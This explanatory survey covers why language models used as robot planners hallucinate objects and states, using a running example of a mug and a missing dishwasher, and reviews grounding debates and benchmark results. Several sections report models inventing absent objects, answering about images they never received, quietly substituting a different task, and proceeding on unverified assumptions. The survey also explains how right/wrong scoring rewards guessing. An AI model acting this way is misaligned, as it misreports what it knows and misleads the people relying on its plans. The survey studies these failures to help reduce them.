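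A typical answer is often right for a kitchen, unlike for a birthday. Suppose 70% of kitchens have a dishwasher. A planner that always assumes one is wrong in 30% of kitchens, and more general knowledge won't lower that figure. A planner that assumes one 70% of the time, as a calibrated base model would, is wrong in 42% of kitchens (0.7 × 0.3 + 0.3 × 0.7). Under right/wrong scoring, always assuming a dishwasher earns 0.7 points on average, so guessing gains much more than it does for a birthday.

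Models can answer questions without the input they need. Hetzscholdt (2026) reports in *AI assistants often write confident analyses of documents they never received* that OpenAI found its o3 model, released in 2025, answered questions about deleted images 86.7% of the time. A robot's planner is in a similar position when its camera feed fails.

The scoring argument also applies to robots. If a benchmark counts only completed tasks, a robot that asks "Which dishwasher?" gets the same zero as one that pulls at the drawers until something breaks. The penalty should depend on how serious the mistake is. Horokh and Rizzo make this point by comparing an error about an elevator's capacity with a wrong expansion of an acronym, which is much less serious. A robot can act on weak evidence when deciding where to look for a mug, because a wrong guess wastes only a few seconds. It should use a much higher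 confidence threshold *t* when deciding which machine to pour water into.

A robot can also go and look, which isn't an option for the birthday question. Whether it does depends on the software around the model. Later sections describe methods for looking, asking and abstaining.

### Presuppositions and associations

The wording of an instruction may also lead a model to guess. "Put the mug in the dishwasher" and "Don't put the mug in the dishwasher" both take for granted that there is a dishwasher, which linguists call a *presupposition*. People seldom write instructions for objects that don't exist, so in training text an instruction that mentions a dishwasher is good evidence that there is one. The text that follows probably gives the next step far more often than it disputes the last one. A model that learns this pattern will tend to continue with "open the dishwasher". No experiment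 cited here isolates this cause, but it would help explain why models accept a user's false assumptions. *The Commit-Abstain Circuit* (Nguyen, Xu and colleagues, 2026) cites evaluations in which even leading models failed to abstain reliably when a question had a false premise or lacked context. Neither larger models nor longer reasoning reliably fixed the problem.

The other reason a model guesses is that certain objects are often mentioned together in text. If the user says only "Deal with the dirty mug", the words "dirty", "mug" and "sink" still make "dishwasher" more likely. Chakraborty and colleagues found signs of this bias in household tasks.

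*Understanding Why Language Models Hallucinate* (Hu, Tong and colleagues, 2026) studies how such associations can override information the model has. In one example, a user wants to go to a car wash 50 meters away and asks whether to walk or drive. Many models recommend walking, even though the car has to be there for the wash, presumably because text often pairs short distances with walking.

One analysis treats guessing as a competition between a frequent association and the constraint that matters. Under its assumptions, the odds of the wrong answer are at least roughly the ratio of the two frequencies in the training text. If dirty mugs went into dishwashers nine times for every time somebody washed them by hand, the odds would be about nine to one for the dishwasher, even with "drawers" in the scene description. But this result assumes that the prompt does not shift the balance between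 the two, which is close to assuming the conclusion. The analysis does allow for a model using the prompt to choose correctly if it has often seen the two cues together in training.

The experiments are more persuasive than the theorem. The first used 500 questions about everyday choices in which the tempting option breaks a constraint stated in the prompt. Gemini chose wrongly in 3.6% of cases, GPT in 8.8%, Claude in 16.2% and DeepSeek in 36.4%. In the second, models had to decide which of two similar scientists matched a description, and many chose wrongly even though they answered correctly when asked about the deciding facts separately. The questions were designed to mislead, so the error rates don't show how often such mistakes occur in ordinary use. But the results suggest that giving a robot's model a correct list of objects may not be enough, because a model can have the relevant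 fact in its prompt and still follow a misleading association.

### Will better models outgrow it?

Models have become much better at this. Artificial Analysis runs a test of factual knowledge, AA-Omniscience, that rewards correct answers and penalizes wrong ones but not abstentions. Scores range from −100 to 100, and 0 means as many wrong answers as right ones. When the test launched in November 2025, Artificial Analysis (2025) reported that leading models scored only slightly above 0. A year later, it listed Google's Gemini 4 Carbon at 54, Claude Opus 5.5 at 48 and Claude Fable 5.1 at 46. The comparison may not be exact, because the test had reached version 1.1 by then (Voss, 2026, *Gemini 4 Carbon Hits 4.2% Hallucination Rate*).

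Fable 5.1 gave the most correct answers, 68%, but didn't have the best score. Its score of 46 implies that about 22% of its answers were wrong. Gemini 4 Carbon, which scored higher, can have been wrong on at most about 14%, because no model exceeded 68% correct. How much a model knows is therefore partly separate from how well it recognizes when not to answer. OpenAI makes the same point with the example of a question in Māori. A small model that knows no Māori can easily decline, while a model that knows a little has to estimate how likely its answer is to be right.

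Better models can therefore guess less, but they still can't account for the missing dishwasher unless they are given that information. Search doesn't fully solve the problem either because, as Kalai and colleagues point out, right/wrong scoring rewards a guess whenever the search finds no clear answer.

Hallucination is not inevitable. Kalai and colleagues prove that a base model that fits its training text well will make certain kinds of errors, but they limit this claim to base models. A program that answered questions from a fixed list, used a calculator for arithmetic and replied "I don't know" to everything else would never hallucinate. Further training can also move a model away from the frequencies in its training text, which lowers the minimum error rate that the proof implies.

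*Incentives or Ontology?* (Ackermann and Emanuilov, 2025), a published reply, disputes this. They argue that a transformer, the type of network behind current language models, always has to produce a continuation and has no internal sense of what it doesn't know, so better grading can't remove the cause. They also report that an external program prevented all false answers in their tests. The program checks each claim against a structured store of facts and forces the model to abstain if the check fails. Part of their argument is about whether words learned only from text refer to anything, which the next section discusses.

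The claim about having to continue is weak, because "I don't know" is also a continuation. Nguyen and colleagues provide evidence against the other claim. In ten models with 3 to 14 billion parameters, they compared the strongest tendency to answer with the strongest tendency to abstain, just before the first word of the reply. In a random pair of one answerable and one unanswerable question, the balance between these tendencies leaned further toward answering for the answerable one about 81% of the time, where chance would be 50%. The models therefore had information about which questions they could answer. But they often failed to act on it, since on average the balance still favored answering for 27% of the unanswerable questions.

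Nguyen and colleagues traced this guessing to a small set of components. Those in earlier layers of the network push toward answering, while later ones push toward abstaining, often too weakly. A small additional program that read these components' activity raised the rate of correct choices between answering and abstaining by 12.2 percentage points. The external check that Ackermann and Emanuilov recommend may still be safer for a robot, but its store of facts would have to cover the robot's kitchen.

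Stronger claims of impossibility come from the theory of computation. *Hallucination, abstention, and computable inseparability* (Imamura, 2026) explains that some yes-or-no questions in mathematics are undecidable, meaning that no program can answer all of them correctly. A system that must always say yes or no will therefore make mistakes. A system that may abstain can avoid every mistake by never answering, so the limit then applies to its *coverage*, the set of questions it answers yes or no. Imamura shows that for certain sets of questions, no program can both cover the whole set and always be right.

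That limit hardly applies to dishwashers, because a robot can look to see whether a kitchen has one. Coverage still matters in practice, because a robot that avoids hallucinating by declining every instruction does no useful work. A robot's designers have to decide how much evidence it needs before it acts, which depends on how bad the consequences of a wrong action would be.

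## Whether learning from text cuts words off from the world

Another common explanation for hallucination is that a language model's words aren't connected to anything in the world. A model has processed the word "dishwasher" many times, but it has never seen, opened or loaded one. This would explain why it might put a dishwasher in a kitchen that has none. Ackermann and Emanuilov's case against better grading rests partly on this idea, which is much older than language models.

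### A dictionary and an octopus

Harnad (1990), in *The Symbol Grounding Problem*, imagines someone trying to learn Chinese from a dictionary that explains Chinese words only in Chinese. Every entry leads only to more characters to look up. This would be hard even for someone who speaks another language, although people who decipher ancient scripts do something similar by drawing on their own language and experience. Harnad considers it impossible for a person with no first language, and reading all of Chinese literature wouldn't help.

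The target was the AI of the time, which consisted of symbols and hand-written rules. The argument has four steps:

1. A program of this kind manipulates symbols by their shape, following rules that make no use of what the symbols stand for.
2. If the program looks up a symbol, it finds only more symbols.
3. No chain of symbols, however long, ends at an object in the world.
4. The symbols therefore have meaning only for the people who read them, unless something that isn't a symbol connects some of them to objects.

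Harnad thought that the senses could make this connection. A neural network would learn to pick out horses and stripes from sensory input. A system that could recognize both could then learn "zebra" from the definition "horse with stripes" and identify a zebra on first sight. Harnad (2023), in *Vector Grounding?*, estimates that as few as around 1,000 words need their own link to the senses, and that definitions built from them can supply the rest of a dictionary.

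Language models are neural networks, but a model that receives only text seems to be back in the dictionary. Bender and Koller (2020), in *Climbing towards NLU*, make this argument about the models of their day. ("NLU" stands for natural language understanding.)

1. Meaning is a relation between expressions and what speakers intend to communicate with them, and these intentions are about things outside language.
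2. The training data of a pure language model contains only *form*, such as the characters on a page.
3. Form alone doesn't contain enough information to work out the relation.
4. A model that learns only from form therefore can't learn meaning.

Bender and Koller support the third premise with a thought experiment. Two English speakers, A and B, live on separate islands and exchange messages by telegraph. A very intelligent octopus taps the cable. It has never seen the islands, but it learns to predict B's replies from the patterns in the messages. One day it cuts the cable and answers A in B's place. It handles small talk well. Then A sends instructions for a coconut catapult and asks how B's version turned out. The octopus can't build the catapult because it doesn't know what a coconut or a rope is, but replying "Cool idea, great job!" may satisfy A. Finally, a bear attacks A, who has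 only some sticks and asks how to make a weapon. Bender and Koller say the octopus would fail here, because useful advice depends on matching words to real things.

This argument has been a poor guide to what models can write. When Bender and Koller put the bear question to GPT-2, the output was "You're not going to get away with this!" But two years later, in the VirtualHome experiment, people judged GPT-3's household plans correct about as often as plans written by people, although GPT-3 had also learned by predicting text. One could reply that the plans are still only form and that readers supply the meaning. That may be right, but then an engineer can no longer use the argument to predict that the text will contain mistakes or to explain why a plan is wrong.

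The argument is also narrower than people sometimes assume. Bender and Koller accept that a model could learn some meaning from text combined with other data, such as photos, and many current models train on images as well. Harnad also limited the original problem, which strictly concerns theories of the mind. A program that does its job doesn't need symbols with a meaning of their own, though robotics might benefit from them.

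### How much of the world is in the text

People write about real dishwashers, so their text reflects where the machines stand and what goes in them. A model can learn a surprising amount about the world from such text. *The Grounding Gap* (2026), a study of how models and people describe abstract concepts, cites earlier work in which language models recovered part of the structure of color perception from text alone. It also cites a weaker match between models and people on sensory and motor ratings. *Does Conceptual Representation Require Embodiment?* (2023) similarly found that models could learn about some things, such as emotion, from language alone, but that their knowledge of sensing and movement was much poorer than people's.

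Other researchers compare the inside of a text model with the inside of a vision model. They take a set of images with captions. For each pair, the vision model finds the *k* most similar images and the language model finds the *k* most similar captions. The score for the pair is the overlap between the two sets of neighbors,

s = |N_image ∩ N_text| / k,

and the researchers average it over all pairs. With 1,024 pairs and *k* = 10, random choices would score about 0.01. Koepke, Zverev and colleagues (2026), in *Back into Plato's Cave*, measured 0.135 for two models that had never trained together, so the models do organize the world in partly similar ways. Herbst, Roschmann and colleagues (2026), in *Where Does Alignment Emerge and What Does It Mean?*, got scores above 0.3 with clean, informative captions, compared with about 0.5 for two models of the same type.

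However, the similarity is coarse. Text models and vision models agree on what kinds of things there are, but much less on the finer differences within each kind. When Koepke and colleagues enlarged the collection to 15 million pairs, the score fell to 0.008. That is still far above chance, but with so many near matches available, the two models chose different ones. For a picture of a car, a vision model might choose another car in the same pose, while a language model might choose a caption about the same make.

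### Reference without a body

A philosophical reply goes further and says that a text-only model's internal states can be about real things. Coelho Mollo and Millière (2023), in *The Vector Grounding Problem*, separate five meanings of "grounding" and argue that only one matters for Harnad's problem. This is *referential grounding*, the connection between a representation and the thing it represents. The final version of the paper, *The Vector Grounding Problem* (2026), gives two conditions for it:

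1. The internal state carries information about something in the world, possibly through a long chain of causes.
2. Evolution, learning or training selected the state because it carries that information.

Text can satisfy the first condition because the chain can be indirect, as it is when people learn about quarks and ancient cities through books and instruments. For the second condition, Coelho Mollo and Millière point to the further training developers use to make answers more accurate. The accuracy of "a dishwasher needs a water supply" depends on facts about dishwashers, so this training favors internal states that carry information about them. They suggest more tentatively that predicting text can sometimes be enough. For instance, a model that learns to predict legal moves in a board game can develop internal states that track the position on the board.

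On this account, a body is neither necessary nor sufficient for a model's states to refer to the world. If an engineer attaches a language model to a robot only to translate commands, the model's states refer to nothing new, because the robot's movements played no part in selecting them. A vision-language-action model differs because its training selects states that help produce successful actions.

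Harnad was not persuaded. He objected that blind people can learn a lot about color from what others tell them because they already connect many other words to their own experience, while a text-only model has no such words to start from. A reader of Coelho Mollo and Millière's 2026 post about the paper also objected that the settings of a simple feedback controller survive because they guide successful behavior, so if that is enough for reference, a thermostat might have it. This objection does limited damage, because Coelho Mollo and Millière claim only that a model's states can refer to things, not that the model understands anything or has a mind. But it does show how modest their claim is. The philosophical question remains open, and Cojocariu (2026), in *How Do We Ground 'Grounding'?*, still considers it unsolved.

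Some researchers who work with robots agree that a body isn't enough, though for the opposite reason. Incao, Mazzola and colleagues (2024), in *A Roadmap for Embodied and Social Grounding in LLMs*, give the example of a person who can't read Aramaic and sees an Aramaic word next to the object it names. If the object is also unfamiliar, the person has two things to work out instead of one. They argue that a robot needs a body that it actively uses, experience that accumulates over time, and the social skills to share that experience with people. For example, a person who has learned that elbows can push as well as hands may open a door with an elbow when their hands are full. Similar knowledge could help our one-armed robot open the closed dishwasher while holding the mug. However, the paper relies on comparisons with human development and doesn't test whether a robot that met all three requirements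 would make fewer mistakes.

### Advice by telephone

Suppose a man has just rented a house that has no dishwasher. He phones his sister to ask what to do with a pile of dirty mugs. She has used dishwashers for twenty years but has never seen the house, and she tells him to put the mugs on the top rack of the dishwasher.

A person who has no information about a house can give useless advice about it even though she understands every word she says. She can recognize and use a dishwasher, as Harnad requires, and she means something by her advice, as Bender and Koller require. She also has the body, experience and social skills that Incao and colleagues ask for. A photo of the kitchen would let her correct her advice without teaching her anything about the word "dishwasher".

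A system can also detect that a thing is present without understanding the word for it. Suppose the landlord puts an electronic tag on every appliance, and a small program reads the tags and prints a list. A robot could rely on the list to find out whether there is a dishwasher, though few people would say the program understands the word "dishwasher". Knowing what a word means is therefore different from knowing whether the thing is here, which requires *scene grounding*, tying a statement to the objects and states actually present.

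| | Uses the word sensibly | Can detect a dishwasher | Has information about this kitchen |
|---|---|---|---|
| Language model with text only | Yes | No | No |
| Sister on the phone | Yes | Yes | No |
| Program that reads tags | No | Yes, if it has a tag | Yes |
| Robot with a camera and a vision-language model | Yes | Usually | Only about what it has seen |

The middle column shows where the old debate matters to an engineer. Some part of the robot has to recognize dishwashers, which is close to what Harnad meant by connecting a word to the senses. The sister can recognize dishwashers too, but that doesn't help her until someone shows her the kitchen. *A Survey of Physical AI* (Zhang, Chen and colleagues, 2026) makes a similar distinction, saying that a model may know that glass is fragile, while a robot must also determine whether the glass is there and where it is.

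A robot that plans to open a dishwasher that isn't there therefore lacks scene grounding. This mistake doesn't depend on whether its words also lack meaning in some deeper sense. A sensible person helping by phone might have asked, "Do you have a dishwasher?" Models often don't ask, more because of how developers train and grade them than because of whether their words refer to things in the world.

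### What writers leave out

Even a complete written list of everything in the kitchen would leave out information the robot needs. "The mug is on the table" doesn't give the mug's *pose* (its exact position and orientation), its weight, or how slippery it is. Zhang and colleagues call language too "sparse and lossy" for such physical states, which also include speed, contact and force.

A small calculation shows why this matters. Suppose the robot holds the mug between two fingers, one on each side. Each finger presses with force *N*, the mug has mass *m*, *g* is the acceleration due to gravity, and *μ* measures the friction between finger and mug. The mug stays up only if

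2μN ≥ mg, so N ≥ mg / 2μ.

For a 350-gram mug and a *μ* of 0.5, each finger must press with at least 3.4 newtons. If the mug is wet and *μ* drops to 0.2, the minimum rises to 8.6 newtons. A model can reproduce the formula from its training text, but no text contains the values for this mug.

Writers also leave out what they think is obvious. Kamath, Hessel and colleagues (2026), in *Scale Can't Overcome Pragmatics*, studied the captions in several collections used to train vision-language models. Someone who posts a picture of two pets will probably write "a cat and a dog", not "a cat left of a dog". In LAION, a collection of about two billion captioned images, they estimate that only 0.1% of captions actually describe a spatial relation, while 3.2% contain the word "black". Negation is just as rare. People have little reason to caption a photo "a kitchen without a dishwasher", so the training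 data contain few examples of the kind of fact our robot needs.

The open models in the study scored an average of 54 percentage points below people on tests of spatial relations, counting, negation and time. Larger models and more data of the same kind didn't close the gap, but captions that the researchers had specifically requested did help. Those models are older than today's leading ones, so the gap may well be smaller now. Developers can still fix the cause by asking people to write down what they normally omit, although this won't work for friction, which someone has to measure.

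### What images and video add

A model that accepts images can receive information about the scene directly and can learn from pictures much that captions omit, but some facts are still invisible. *TouchBench* (Zeng, Kou and colleagues, 2026) tested this with 900 short clips of five people, each wearing a head camera and a glove with pressure sensors, as they handled everyday objects. The important property, such as the level of liquid in a bottle, was visible in some clips and hidden in others, for instance because the bottle was opaque. Four vision-language models, including Claude Opus 5, compared pairs of clips and answered questions such as which bottle held more. The researchers also converted the glove's readings into a line of text with 34 numbers, such as peak pressure and contact area.

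| What the models received | Visible property | Hidden property |
|---|---|---|
| Video only | 66.4% | 49.8% |
| Glove readings only | 57.4% | 68.7% |
| Both | 69.7% | 62.9% |

With video alone, the models did no better on hidden properties than the 50% expected from guessing, and three of the four chose the second clip most of the time. The difference between visible and hidden properties remained when Zeng and colleagues compared only tasks that had both versions, so it was not just due to harder tasks.

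The glove results complicate the claim that language can't carry physical information, because the models received the readings as text and the readings helped. Ordinary writing leaves out force mainly because nobody has measured it. Once a sensor has, a few numbers can be enough to tell which bottle is fuller. But a gripper needs a rapid stream of readings to stop a mug slipping, and a summary of a whole clip can't replace that. Adding video to the readings also made the models worse at judging hidden properties, which suggests that they relied too much on images that didn't contain the answer.

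Further training on video narrowed the gap unevenly. Zeng and colleagues trained one of the models on clips from four participants and tested it on the fifth. With video alone, it reached 99.5% on visible properties but only 67.4% on hidden ones, which it probably inferred from indirect visual clues. Adding glove readings raised the score on hidden properties to 73.1%. At least in narrow tasks like these, training on images can teach a model much more about properties the camera shows than about those it doesn't.

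Unlike a model that watches a video, a robot can pick up a bottle and feel its weight, but its software has to recognize when this is necessary. *New Evidence, Same Choice* (2026) tests this decision with simple mechanics problems. The test shows a model the result of one experiment, such as how far a block slid. The model must then either answer a question about a new trial or first choose another measurement, such as the block's mass. The best of six open models made both decisions correctly for only 5.9% of image pairs. Some models also misread the measurements or ignored the required answer format, so not all of the failures came from poor judgment about when to measure.

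## How often models invent objects and states

A robot's planner can receive a correct list of everything in the kitchen and still plan to use a dishwasher that isn't on it. To measure how often this happens, Chakraborty and colleagues gave 12 language models household instructions with written scene descriptions, then applied the formal test described earlier to the goals the models returned. The models date from 2024 and early 2025, and much more capable ones have since replaced them. The exact rates are therefore out of date, but some of the patterns recur in newer models.

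### Making the instruction and the scene disagree

The researchers started from the prompts of an older benchmark that uses VirtualHome and BEHAVIOR. In those prompts, the scene normally contains what the task requires. They made 2,574 new prompts by introducing one of four changes, shown here with the mug task:

| Change | Example | Correct response | Prompts (VirtualHome / BEHAVIOR) |
|---|---|---|---|
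| Mention an absent object in the instruction | "Put the mug in the dishwasher near the microwave," with no microwave in the scene | The original goals | 338 / 100 |
| Remove a needed object from the scene | The list has no dishwasher | No plan | 582 / 678 |
| Rename the objects in the scene | The list says "cup" where the instruction says "mug" | The original goals, with the new names | 338 / 100 |
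| Replace the whole scene | The list has only a bed and a lamp | No plan | 338 / 100 |

GPT-4o wrote the synonyms and the distracting mentions. The researchers showed it an example instruction about washing clothes. In the altered version, the washing machine was "near the dishwasher" and the robot had to keep a vacuum cleaner out of the way.

The next table gives CHAIR scores for VirtualHome, meaning the percentage of objects named in a model's goals that were not in the scene.

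| Model | Original prompts | Absent object mentioned | Needed object removed | Objects renamed | Scene replaced |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Llama-3-8B | 3.7 | 25.6 | 20.4 | 17.0 | 38.5 |
| GPT-4o | 1.0 | 2.9 | 7.6 | 22.6 | 36.8 |
| Claude 3.5 Sonnet | 2.1 | 2.2 | 16.6 | 31.0 | 14.4 |
| Gemini 2.0 Flash | 0.0 | 0.0 | 2.2 | 3.0 | 6.0 |
| Gemini 2.5 Flash, with thinking | 0.5 | 0.6 | 22.4 | 5.7 | 36.0 |
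| Gemini 2.5 Flash, without thinking | 1.3 | 2.1 | 14.4 | 12.7 | 18.4 |

The larger models mostly left the distracting mentions out of their goals, while Llama-3-8B often included them. Replacing the scene caused the most trouble for nearly every model, but Claude had the most trouble with renaming, which raised its rate to 31.0%.

The case where one needed object is removed most closely matches the kitchen without a dishwasher. The CHAIR scores understate the problem here because the goals also name many real objects. The POPE score measures how often the removed object appeared in the goals. This happened in 31.1% of cases for GPT-4o (181 of 582 prompts), 45.5% for Claude, 50.9% for Gemini 2.5 Flash with thinking and 8.3% for Gemini 2.0 Flash.

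Whether models invented a missing object also depended on the object. When both the soap and the washing machine were absent from a laundry task, models tended to invent the machine but not the soap. Chakraborty and colleagues attribute this to which objects usually appear together in text. Models invented as many objects as the instruction seemed to need. When told to put "the books" in a carton in a scene without books, one model returned goals for two numbered books.

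Rates were mostly lower in BEHAVIOR, where instructions come close to stating the goal, such as placing a modem under a table. An instruction in VirtualHome may say only to write an email, so the model has to work out that this involves a computer and a keyboard. But when scenes were replaced, some of the smaller models did worse in BEHAVIOR. Gemma-2-9B, for example, had a CHAIR score of 73.1% in BEHAVIOR and 52.6% in VirtualHome.

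### What the rates would mean in a home

Chakraborty and colleagues wrote these prompts to provoke mistakes. On the original prompts, 11 of the 12 models had CHAIR scores below 6% in VirtualHome, and all 12 scored below 2% in BEHAVIOR. The paper's abstract emphasizes rates "up to 40×" higher than on the original prompts, but such ratios mean little when the starting rate is close to zero. In the paper's results, Gemini 2.5 Flash rose from 0.5% to 36.0%, a factor of 72.

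The rate in a home depends on how often people ask for things that aren't there, which the study doesn't measure. If one instruction in 20 depends on a missing object, a model that accepts such objects 31.1% of the time would plan to use a missing object for about 1.6% of all instructions. In the first week after a move, when perhaps one instruction in four depends on something missing from the new kitchen, the figure would be 7.8%.

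Some of the counted errors are also doubtful, especially those that come only from renaming. Without the renamed prompts, Claude's highest rate in VirtualHome would be 16.6%.

Finally, the researchers did not have a robot carry out the written goals. A program that checks every name against the scene list would reject an invented dishwasher before the robot moved. Without such a check, the robot may well act on the invented object. *LIBERO-PRO* (2025) describes a vision-language-action model that still reached for a bottle of salad dressing at its usual spot after researchers had removed it.

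### Noticing that an object is missing

Gemini 2.5 Flash hallucinated more in replaced scenes when it reasoned at length before answering. Its CHAIR score there was 36.0% with thinking mode on and 18.4% with it off. It also did worse with thinking on when a needed object was missing. Thinking helped most with renamed objects, where the rate fell from 12.7% to 5.7%, and it slightly lowered the already small rates for the original prompts and the distracting mentions. Matching "soap" to "detergent" takes some inference, and a model that is good at inference may also be better at finding reasons to attempt an impossible task.

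The written reasoning of two small models fits this explanation. Both received a laundry task and a list of objects in the scene, which contained only a table, a cupboard and a plate. One of them, a version of Qwen trained on the output of DeepSeek's R1 model, wrote that the washing machine was not in the list but included it anyway as "implied because the task involves loading clothes into it". The model read the list correctly but treated the instruction as better evidence of what was in the room.

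The user may well be right if the robot has seen only part of the house. But the prompts asked for goals that use the listed objects, and a robot can't load a machine whose location it doesn't know. Reporting the conflict would have been better.

### Adding pictures and more video

The main experiments used text alone. In a smaller test, Chakraborty and colleagues gave three vision-language models an image of the scene, a text description or both, with instructions that mentioned absent objects. Gemma-3-12B included 36.7% of the absent objects when it had only the image, 33.0% with only the text and 24.1% with both. The other two models also included the most with only the image and the fewest with both. The researchers suggest that the models checked one source against the other. This is plausible, but having more information could also explain the result. The test covered only absent objects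 mentioned in passing, because removing an object such as a washing machine from the image would have meant changing the simulator.

More visual information doesn't necessarily help a model notice that the user is wrong. When Dang and colleagues increased the number of indoor video frames that GPT-4o received from 8 to 32, its score on scenes that contradict common sense, such as a toothbrush in an odd place, rose from 45.7 to 57.0 out of 100. But with 32 frames it almost never told the user that a question made no sense, and its score on questions that referred to something ambiguous, incorrect or missing fell from 9.5 to 7.7. People scored 82.7 on those questions.

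### Telling the model that it is wrong

Chakraborty and colleagues also tried two ways of having a model correct its own answer. In *Knowledge-Augmented Feedback*, they told the model that its previous response was inconsistent with the scene and asked it to refine the response. In *Self-Correcting Woodpecker*, they also named the invented objects, for example by saying that the scene did not contain a washing machine.

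The table shows what percentage of the missing objects still appeared in the goals for replaced scenes in VirtualHome:

| Model | No feedback | General feedback | Feedback naming the objects |
|---|---|---|---|
| Llama-3-8B | 66.5 | 59.1 | 25.4 |
| Gemma-2-9B | 66.8 | 60.6 | 34.7 |
| Qwen-14B | 70.7 | 55.4 | 42.4 |

Naming the objects worked much better, but to write that message, a robot's software would need to know which objects the model invented. Software that knows this could reject the goals without asking the model again. Even with the message, Qwen-14B used 42.4% of the missing objects. When the invented objects were only distractors, the same kind of message brought the rate down to about 5% or less for all three models. A model can easily leave out a microwave that plays no part in a task, but it would have to give up a laundry task if it left out the washing machine.

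Named feedback looks less effective when measured by CHAIR. Gemma-2-9B scored 38.8% with general feedback and 38.2% with named feedback, even though it used far fewer of the original missing objects with named feedback. Its answers may have become shorter, or it may have invented other objects instead, but the published scores are not enough to tell which.

### Wrong goals made of real objects

A model can also pass the test for hallucination by switching to a different task. In the earlier example, a model planned to turn on a shower because there was no washing machine. Another model, told to pick up a cat and stroke it, noted that there was no cat in the scene, said that it could not fulfill the goal, and then set itself the goal of picking up some clothes. A third, told to wax the dust off a vehicle, chose to remove dust from a bed and a door.

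To find out how common such substitutions are, Chakraborty and colleagues counted how many of the answers without invented objects were refusals or empty plans. For replaced scenes, where almost any plan is wrong, the share was 73.7% for Gemini 2.0 Flash, 66.4% for Claude 3.5 Sonnet, 43.3% for Gemini 2.5 Flash and 19.0% for Llama-3.3-70B. Gemini 2.0 Flash had a hallucination rate of only 6.0% on these prompts, but about a quarter of its answers without invented objects were still plans for an impossible task.

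When a single object was missing, refusal rates ranged from 2.7% to 20.0%. The researchers consider 100% ideal here too, which seems too strict. If the kitchen has everything except soap, a robot could reasonably put the clothes in the machine and tell the user what is missing. Turning on the shower is different because it doesn't help achieve the user's goal.

Even when nothing was missing, many goals were wrong. On the original VirtualHome prompts, Claude's hallucination-free answers included 68% of the correct goals, but only 28% of the goals in those answers were correct. One cause is that models often list an intermediate step as part of the final result, according to *Embodied Agent Interface* (Li, Zhao and colleagues, 2024), the source of those prompts. For a task called "Drink", GPT-4o included an open freezer among its goals. In the mug task, the equivalent mistake would be to list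 an open dishwasher as a goal because the robot had to open it at some point.

### Invented names and forgotten steps

Li and colleagues tested 18 models and sorted the errors by type. In one test, a model received the initial scene, the goal and a description of the available actions, and had to plan a sequence of actions, which a simulator then ran. The 2024 results below give the percentage of plans with each error. "Invented name" refers to an object or action that does not exist in the simulator.

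| Model | Simulator | Invented name | Missing step | Wrong order | Affordance error | Unneeded step |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| GPT-4o | VirtualHome | 2.0 | 15.1 | 0.3 | 0.0 | 2.3 |
| GPT-4o | BEHAVIOR | 1.0 | 36.0 | 9.0 | 1.0 | 0.0 |
| Claude 3.5 Sonnet | VirtualHome | 2.0 | 14.4 | 0.3 | 1.6 | 1.3 |
| Claude 3.5 Sonnet | BEHAVIOR | 0.0 | 25.0 | 5.0 | 1.0 | 2.0 |
| o1-preview | VirtualHome | 11.5 | 12.1 | 0.0 | 0.3 | 2.0 |
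| o1-preview | BEHAVIOR | 0.0 | 6.0 | 0.0 | 2.0 | 3.0 |

Forgotten steps were the most common of these errors, and the missing step was typically opening a container before taking something out. Plans average 14.6 steps in BEHAVIOR compared with 8.8 in VirtualHome, which gives models more chances to forget one. OpenAI's o1-preview, an early reasoning model, forgot far fewer steps in BEHAVIOR than the other models did. The scenes in this test were complete, so the low rates of invention don't conflict with the high rates found after Chakraborty and colleagues removed objects. An engineer whose robot always has a correct scene and a feasible task would gain more from fixing forgotten steps than from preventing invented objects.

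### Invented states

Measured rates of state hallucination look low. In VirtualHome, GPT-4o's rate stayed between 1.2% and 2.0% under all conditions, and Gemini 2.0 Flash invented no states. The highest rate there was 15.0%, for Gemma-2-9B with replaced scenes. However, Chakraborty and colleagues introduced no contradictions about states and counted a state as hallucinated only if it was not on the list of allowed states.

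This leaves out many false assumptions. A plan to put the mug into a closed dishwasher assumes that the door is open. By the definition used here, that is a hallucination about the door's state, but Li and colleagues would record it as a missing step. Some of the 15% to 36% they report as missing steps for GPT-4o may therefore be state hallucinations.

More recent work on robot movement uses a definition closer to this one. *Sparse Feature Policy Unlearning Mitigates State Hallucination in Vision-Language-Action Models* (2026) defines a state hallucination as continuing to act on a state that the robot has not achieved. For example, the gripper closes on air, moves to the dishwasher and opens over the rack as if it had been holding the mug. If the fingers touch the mug and it slips, the slip does not count as a hallucination, but continuing to the dishwasher without the mug does. Checking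 states against a list of allowed ones can't detect this kind of error.

Models that only watch also struggle to keep track of changes. *ENACT* (2025) tested whether vision-language models could follow changes in a household scene during an interaction, as seen from the agent's viewpoint. The models' most common error was inventing changes, and they also left out many real ones.

### Newer models and the habit of going ahead

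*The Yes-Man Syndrome* (Yeke, Temirel and colleagues, May 2026) tested later models with images from real robot datasets. Claude Sonnet 4.6 described 1,250 images, and a program with fixed rules and templates turned the descriptions into 6,069 instructions that a robot should not simply carry out. Some instructions named an absent object, such as a rubber duck. Others were ambiguous, contradictory, physically impossible or based on a false premise, such as turning off a monitor that is already off.

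The best of six models, Gemini 2.5 Flash, declined or asked for clarification in 39.0% of cases. Gemini Robotics-ER 1.6, which Google built for robot planning, did so in 16.5% and Qwen 3.5 27B in 9.2%. GPT-5.4 and Claude Sonnet 4.6 also did so less often than Gemini 2.5 Flash, although they are newer. Gemini 2.5 Flash is the only model that both studies tested, though Chakraborty and colleagues used a preview version.

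On average, the six models held back most often when an object was absent (41.3% of instructions) and least often when a reference was ambiguous (2.6%). They therefore still went ahead with nearly 59% of the instructions that named something absent. More reasoning again made performance worse, as GPT-5.4 declined less often at higher reasoning levels. Model size made little difference within the GPT-5.4 family, whereas smaller models had hallucinated more in the earlier study.

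Yeke and colleagues then had another model sort the cases in which GPT-5.4 should have declined but didn't. In the largest group, 964 cases, GPT-5.4 picked one of several possible objects without asking. It invented a specific target in 430 cases, about 7% of all the instructions. In another 258, it assumed a state it hadn't verified or assumed that the task was feasible. These counts are approximate because some groups overlap in meaning. In a further 702 cases, GPT-5.4 treated an uncertain object as if the image had confirmed it, and some of these could easily be inventions too.

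Under the benchmark's strict scoring, failures include 287 cases in which GPT-5.4 proposed to look for the object and then planned as though the search would succeed. Looking was a sensible first step for a robot that had only a single picture, but the model should have waited for the result before planning the rest. Other benchmarks have strict rules about tentative answers. *When Robots Should Say "I Don't Know"* (2025), which tests models with questions about scenes, counts any candidate answer as a failure to abstain, even one given with low confidence. Yet such an answer may be what a robot needs when it is deciding where to look for a mug.

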